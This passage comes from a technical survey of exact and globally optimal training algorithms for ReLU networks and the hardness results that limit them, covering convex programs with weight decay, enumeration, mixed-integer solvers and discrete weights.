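Here, just deciding whether the target network is almost zero is hard, even before one tries to design a smaller network. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) had already proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a deep ReLU network with one input computes a non-zero function. In the training problem, by contrast, every sample is written out in the input. Checking all the intervals in Lee's target would take exponentially many samples in the number of variables, so the proof does not give a reduction to training on a data set of polynomial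 size.

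## 2020 to 2026: Exact training algorithms and the limits on them

Since 2020, several papers have given algorithms that train neural networks to a global optimum. These algorithms are consistent with the hardness proofs because they change the objective, fix quantities that can grow in the proofs, or take exponential time in the worst case.

### A convex program for wide networks

The algorithm of Arora and colleagues solves a separate convex program for every combination of activation patterns, with one pattern per unit. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, showed that a single convex program is enough if it includes every pattern. Their result requires a wide enough network and an objective that includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

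For units with weight vectors u and coefficients α, the objective is

½ Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)² + (β/2) Σ (|u|² + α²).

The first sum runs over the n samples and the second over the units, |u| is the length of u, and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. A bias counts as a weight on a constant input.

Multiplying u by some c > 0 and dividing α by c leaves the unit's output unchanged. Among these rescalings, the penalty is smallest when |u| = |α|. It then equals β|v|, where v = |α|u is the weight vector with the coefficient's magnitude moved inside the unit.

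Now suppose two units have the same sign and the same activation pattern. A single unit whose weight vector is the sum of theirs gives the same total output on every sample. Its weight vector is no longer than the other two combined, so merging them never raises the objective. The best network therefore needs at most one unit for each combination of sign and pattern. With P possible patterns, the unknowns are a vector vᵢ for the positive unit and a vector v′ᵢ for the negative unit with pattern i. The program is:

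minimise ½ Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)² + β Σᵢ (|vᵢ| + |v′ᵢ|), subject to

- vᵢ·xⱼ ≥ 0 and v′ᵢ·xⱼ ≥ 0 if sample j is active in pattern i;
- vᵢ·xⱼ ≤ 0 and v′ᵢ·xⱼ ≤ 0 if it is not.

Here f(xⱼ) is the sum of (vᵢ − v′ᵢ)·xⱼ over the patterns in which sample j is active. The sum is linear in the unknowns, so the program is convex. Every non-zero vector in the solution becomes a unit of the network.

The program can't limit the number of units, because such a limit would not be convex. The average of two networks with k units each may need 2k units. The result therefore holds only for networks with at least m\* units, where m\* is the size of the smallest optimal network. For smaller networks, the program gives only a lower bound on the objective. Pilanci and Ergen give the bound m\* ≤ n + 1, but n units are always enough. If more than n units were active, their outputs on the n samples would be linearly dependent,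 so we could rescale the units until one vanished without changing the network's outputs. At an optimum, this rescaling doesn't change the penalty either.

Take the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with labels 1, 0 and 1, and let β = 0.1. There are six patterns, so the program has twelve vectors with two entries each. Its solution is the network

0.8[x]+ + 0.8[−x]+ + [0.1]+,

which outputs 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. Half the squared error is 0.015 and the penalty is 0.17, for a total of 0.185. The network [x]+ + [−x]+ fits the data perfectly but has a penalty of 0.2. The global optimum of the regularised problem is therefore not the network with the smallest training error. It is also unique and has three units, so two units can come close to 0.185 but can't reach it.

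### The number of patterns and the running time

Pilanci and Ergen bound the number of patterns by

P ≤ 2 Σ C(n − 1, i), with i running from 0 to r − 1,

where r is the rank of the data matrix. This matrix has one row per sample, and a bias adds a column of ones, so r is usually d + 1. For the corners of a triangle, the bound is 2(1 + 2 + 1) = 8, which is the correct number.

A standard solver takes time O(d³r³(n/r)^(3r)), which is polynomial in n for fixed dimension and does not have the number of units in the exponent. Pilanci and Ergen call this an exponential improvement over the algorithm of Arora and colleagues, but the two algorithms solve different problems. Pilanci and Ergen's program does not find the smallest training error for a given small k.

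In high dimensions the program is too large to write down, so Pilanci and Ergen also tried including only some of the patterns. On 106 images with 100 input dimensions, the best of three such versions reached a lower objective than stochastic gradient descent. That version included the patterns of the network that gradient descent had already found. Solving a program with only some of the patterns does not guarantee a global optimum.

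### Why weight decay does not remove the hardness

Pilanci and Ergen wrote that the exponential dependence on dimension cannot be improved unless P = NP, citing the theorem of Boob and colleagues. That theorem is about networks with two hidden units and no penalty, so it does not cover wide networks with weight decay. Wang and Pilanci (2023) proved a hardness result for wide networks that classify samples labeled 1 or −1 in *Polynomial-Time Solutions for ReLU Network Training*. One version of their problem is to find the network with the smallest weight-decay penalty such that yⱼf(xⱼ) ≥ 1 for every sample.

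The proof uses the dual of the convex program, which produces lower bounds on the objective. For Pilanci and Ergen's squared-error version, choose a number rⱼ for each sample such that every weight vector u of length 1 satisfies

|Σⱼ rⱼ[u·xⱼ]+| ≤ β.

The objective is then at least ½ Σⱼ yⱼ² − ½ Σⱼ (yⱼ − rⱼ)² for a network of any width. In the example above, the numbers 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1 give a bound of exactly 0.185, which proves that the solution is optimal. Such a bound can also show how far a network found by gradient descent is from the optimum.

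Checking the condition on u is hard in high dimension. If every rⱼ is positive, the largest value of the sum is the length of the longest vector that can be made by adding some of the vectors rⱼxⱼ. Choosing which ones to add is a form of Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Wang and Pilanci prove that, even if every label is 1, it is NP-hard to get within about 0.6% of the smallest penalty. They prove the same for the hinge loss with weight decay, but squared error does not meet their theorem's conditions.

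They also identify data for which the problem is easy. Suppose the inner product of two inputs is never negative when their labels agree and never positive when their labels differ. Two units are then enough, one for each class. The shortest weight vector that fits a class is a combination of that class's inputs with non-negative coefficients, so each unit is inactive on the other class. Two small convex programs therefore find the optimum. If only the condition on differing labels holds, a randomised algorithm comes within about 25% of the optimum in polynomial time.

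### Constant-size networks with several layers

Brand and colleagues extended the enumeration method to networks with several layers and several outputs in which each hidden unit has exactly one outgoing connection. For a network with w non-input units, their algorithm finds a global optimum in time n^O(d·w·2^w) times a polynomial in the length of the data. This is polynomial in n only when d and w are held constant, and in every hardness proof at least one of them grows.

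Because each hidden unit has only one outgoing connection, the algorithm can again reduce every weight after the first layer to a sign, working backward from the last hidden layer. Fixing the signs and activation patterns then leaves a convex quadratic program, as it does for one hidden layer.

The factor 2^w comes from the deeper units. The input to a second-layer unit is piecewise linear in the data, with the same linear function applying to all samples that activate the same earlier units. The unit therefore divides each such group of samples by a hyperplane, but a single hyperplane doesn't describe how it divides the whole dataset. With x earlier units, there are at most 2^x groups. A hyperplane divides each group in one of n^O(d) ways, so the later unit has n^O(d·2^x) possible activation patterns.

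For example, a network in which four units feed two units, which feed one output, has w = 7, so for data in the plane d·w·2^w is 1,792. The running time is polynomial in n, but an algorithm with an exponent anywhere near that size is unusable.

The condition on outgoing connections excludes the networks for which Bertschinger and colleagues proved training ∃R-complete, in which two outputs share the hidden units. Brand and colleagues suggest replacing each shared unit with one copy per connection. The new network satisfies the condition, has the same depth, and can represent everything the old one could. However, a perfect fit for the new network does not always give one for the original. In the ∃R construction, the constraint X · Y = 1 holds because both outputs have to bend in the same place, but with separate copies they can bend in different places.

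Brand and colleagues describe the complexity of training other constant-size ReLU networks as wide open. But general methods for polynomial systems already seem to solve the yes-or-no version in polynomial time. A fixed number of weights allows only polynomially many activation patterns, and each pattern leaves a polynomial system with a fixed number of unknowns.

### A solver for classification errors

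According to *Deep-ICE* (He, Miao and Little, 2025), nobody had published an implementation of Arora and colleagues' algorithm in the eight years after it appeared. The paper's own solver runs on a graphics card and minimises the number of misclassified samples instead of the squared error. *Functional design of efficient and parallelizable combinatorial generators using convolution* (2025), which covers the same enumeration technique, also states that no public solution existed before it.

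The experiments use a maxout unit, which outputs the largest of k linear functions. It classifies a sample as positive if at least one of these functions is positive there, so the classification depends only on which side of each function's hyperplane the sample lies. For k = 2, deciding whether a unit can classify every sample correctly is essentially Megiddo's separability problem, which is NP-complete.

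To count errors, it is enough to consider hyperplanes that pass through d of the samples, of which there are C(n, d). The solver tries every choice of k of them with every orientation, which takes time of order n^(dk+1) for fixed d and k. In the largest exact run that He and colleagues describe in detail, 704 samples in the plane give 247,456 lines and about 3.1 × 10¹⁰ pairs of lines. With four orientations for each pair, there are about 1.2 × 10¹¹ configurations, which the solver can check within minutes. These are the numbers of errors on the 704 samples:

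| Method | Misclassified samples |
|---|---|
| Exact optimum, two lines | 16 |
| Exact optimum, one line | 19 |
| Support vector machine, one line | 23 |
| Gradient descent, two lines | 25 |

In the gradient descent solution, the second line lay outside the data and had no effect.

The measured running times grew about as steeply as expected from the theory. For two lines in the plane, the time grew roughly as n^3.95, where n is the number of data points, so doubling the data multiplied the running time by about 15. For two hyperplanes in four dimensions, the exponent was 8.88.

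He and colleagues also report results on eleven public data sets with up to 51,433 samples, but most of these are not exact. The solver searched the full data only when fitting a single hyperplane to five of the smaller sets. In the other cases, a heuristic first selected a representative subset. On a set with 1,941 samples and 27 features, accuracy on the training data fell from 77.8% with one hyperplane to 76.7% with three. The best possible training accuracy can't fall when hyperplanes are added, so the three-hyperplane result was not optimal. Gradient descent with three hyperplanes reached 78.3%.

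The method did better on held-out data than the support vector machine and ordinary gradient descent for all eleven sets. For the 704 samples, average test accuracy with two lines was 97.6%, compared with 97.0% for gradient descent. He and colleagues mention choosing among many candidate solutions by "validation or test performance", and choosing by test performance would inflate the test figures. The reported times, such as 0.45 seconds for the 704 samples, are when the solver first beat the other methods, not when it finished.

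The paper by He and colleagues claims optimality for ReLU networks too, but its argument doesn't cover them fully. The sign of a sum of ReLUs can depend on the size of the weights as well as on the hyperplanes. For example, [x + 1]+ − 2[x]+ changes sign at x = 1, although its units bend at −1 and 0. Changing the 2 to a 3 moves the sign change to ½ without moving either bend. A search over hyperplanes and orientations alone can therefore miss the best network. The paper also states that the method extends to any computable loss without extra computation, but with squared error, finding the best weights for each pattern requires solving a convex program.

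### Mixed-integer programming

Another approach is to give the problem to a general-purpose solver. For one hidden layer with fixed output signs, introduce a variable s for each unit and sample that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. If z is the unit's weighted sum and B is a limit on its size, the conditions

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ Bs and h ≤ z + B(1 − s)

force h to equal [z]+. The solver then branches on the nk binary variables and discards a branch when a lower bound shows that it cannot beat the best solution found so far. In the worst case it still has to examine exponentially many branches.

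*Mathematical Programming Models for Exact and Interpretable Formulation of Neural Networks* (2025) used the commercial solver Gurobi in this way to train and prune networks on small, standard data sets of irises, wines and breast cancer cases. Each run stopped after two hours, or earlier if the solver had proved its solution to be within 1% of optimal. On the breast cancer data, the network kept one hidden layer and reached 98.2% accuracy. The paper describes the final gap of 8.6% between the best solution and the lower bound as near-global optimality, but the solver had not proved that the solution was optimal, though it could be.

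### Weights from a finite set

Computers store each weight with a limited number of bits, and many deployed networks use only a few. The number of possible weight combinations is therefore finite, but it is too large to train by trying them all. A network with ten inputs and three hidden units has 33 weights and biases in its hidden layer. With eight bits each, they allow 2²⁶⁴ combinations, about 3 × 10⁷⁹.

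Restricting the weights can make training harder. Doron-Arad (2024), in *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely*, proved that training is NP-hard when the problem input lists the allowed values for every weight and bias, even with one sample and one input dimension. The proof is a reduction from subset sum. Given non-negative integers a₁, …, a_k and a target T, it constructs a network with k hidden units. Unit i may have input weight 0 or aᵢ, all output weights are 1, and all biases are 0. The only sample has input 1 and label T, so the network can fit it exactly if and only if some of the integers add up to T. The proof uses identity activations, but their inputs are never negative, so ReLUs give the same result.

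A network with discrete weights can be unable to fit this sample even when it has far more units than data points, although a single unit with real weights can fit it.

Doron-Arad also proved hardness for a single hidden unit by reduction from exact set cover, which asks for a given number of subsets that together contain each element exactly once. The unit has one weight per subset, which must be 0 or 1. The training samples require the weights of the subsets containing each element to add up to 1, and all the weights to add up to the required number of subsets. If the weights could be any real numbers, a linear program could find an exact fit. Restricting them to 0 or 1 rules out the fractional solutions that make that problem easy.

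Doron-Arad gives an algorithm for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the input, multiplied by M^O(n), where M is the largest number the network can compute. It is efficient when there are few samples and the numbers are small, even if the network is very wide. He calls it a theoretical proof of concept that is unlikely to perform well in practice. He also notes that people who compress real networks can choose the allowed values, so worst-case hardness has little bearing on their methods.

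### Networks at least as wide as their data

With real weights and at least as many units as distinct inputs, minimising the training error is easy. Choose a random direction a, so that with probability 1 the values tᵢ = a·xᵢ are all different, and number the samples so that t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ. The function

y₁ + c₁[a·x − t₁]+ + … + cₙ₋₁[a·x − tₙ₋₁]+

can then pass through every label. The coefficient c₁ sets the slope between the first two samples, and each later coefficient changes the slope at the next sample. The constant y₁ takes one more unit, for a total of n. For the V-shaped data (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 1), this gives 1 − [x]+ + 2[x − 1]+, which fits all three samples.

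If an input occurs several times with different labels, no network can fit all the labels, but fitting their average minimises the squared error. In 2018, Boob and colleagues gave a randomised polynomial-time algorithm for training a network with n hidden units and an output ReLU.

The construction fails when the network has fewer units than there are distinct inputs, and all the hardness proofs for training error with real weights use such networks.

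### What this explains about gradient descent

Many practical networks have more weights than training samples, so NP-hardness does not prevent gradient descent from fitting their data. Computing the exact gradient at each step is also efficient. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that it takes polynomial time for ReLU networks of any depth with rational weights.

The existence of an exact fit does not explain why gradient descent finds one. Pilanci and Ergen cite several proofs that gradient descent finds an exact fit when the network is very wide and the initial weights are random. In these proofs, almost none of the hidden units move far from their initial values, so the network barely learns new features. They also cite experiments in which this theory does not fully explain how well real networks perform.

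Their experiments show that having more units than samples is not always enough to reach the global optimum, at least when the objective includes weight decay. They trained networks on five samples with one input, running stochastic gradient descent ten times for each width. With 8 units, runs got stuck at local minima above the global optimum. More runs reached the optimum with 15 units, and more still with 50.

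Width does not explain good performance on new data either. The construction above fits the samples along a random direction, and there is no reason to expect it to predict well between them. When a network has fewer units than samples, a good result from gradient descent doesn't show that it found the global minimum. In the experiment with 704 samples, gradient descent classified 96% of them correctly but still got 25 wrong.

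### How many patterns enumeration must try

With n = 100 samples in general position and a bias, the bound on the number of patterns is exact. For d = 2, one unit has

2(1 + 99 + 4,851) = 9,902 patterns.

For d = 10, it has about 3.5 × 10¹³. Both counts are smaller than the rough estimates nᵈ = 10⁴ and 10²⁰. Each unit also has two possible signs, so k units have (2P)ᵏ combinations. The last column of the table assumes a computer that solves a million convex programs per second.

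| Dimension d | Units k | Convex programs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 19,804 | 0.02 seconds |
| 2 | 3 | 7.8 × 10¹² | 90 days |
| 10 | 1 | 7.0 × 10¹³ | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 3 | 3.4 × 10⁴¹ | 10²⁸ years |

Reordering the units gives the same network, so an efficient program could run almost six times faster when k = 3. This would reduce 90 days to about 15 but make no practical difference in the last row.

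Pilanci and Ergen's program for the same data has 59,412 unknowns when d = 2, regardless of the number of units. When d = 10, it has about 7.7 × 10¹⁴, so storing one solution at eight bytes per number would take about six petabytes.

### Judging a claim of efficient global training

Four questions help in judging such a claim:

1. What does the algorithm minimise? A global optimum for weight decay or for the number of misclassified samples need not have the smallest squared error.
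2. How wide is the network? With as many units as distinct inputs, zero error is easy to reach.
3. How does the running time depend on d and k? An exact algorithm whose time is polynomial in n and d, even for one unit, would prove that P = NP.
4. Did the run end with a proof of optimality? This requires either a complete search or a lower bound equal to the best value found.

Set cover also provides a direct test of any method claimed to train one ReLU exactly on any data. One can encode an instance whose smallest cover has a known size t\* and check whether the method reaches the error t\*γ². The arithmetic has to be precise, because one extra subset can change the error by less than the default tolerance of many solvers.
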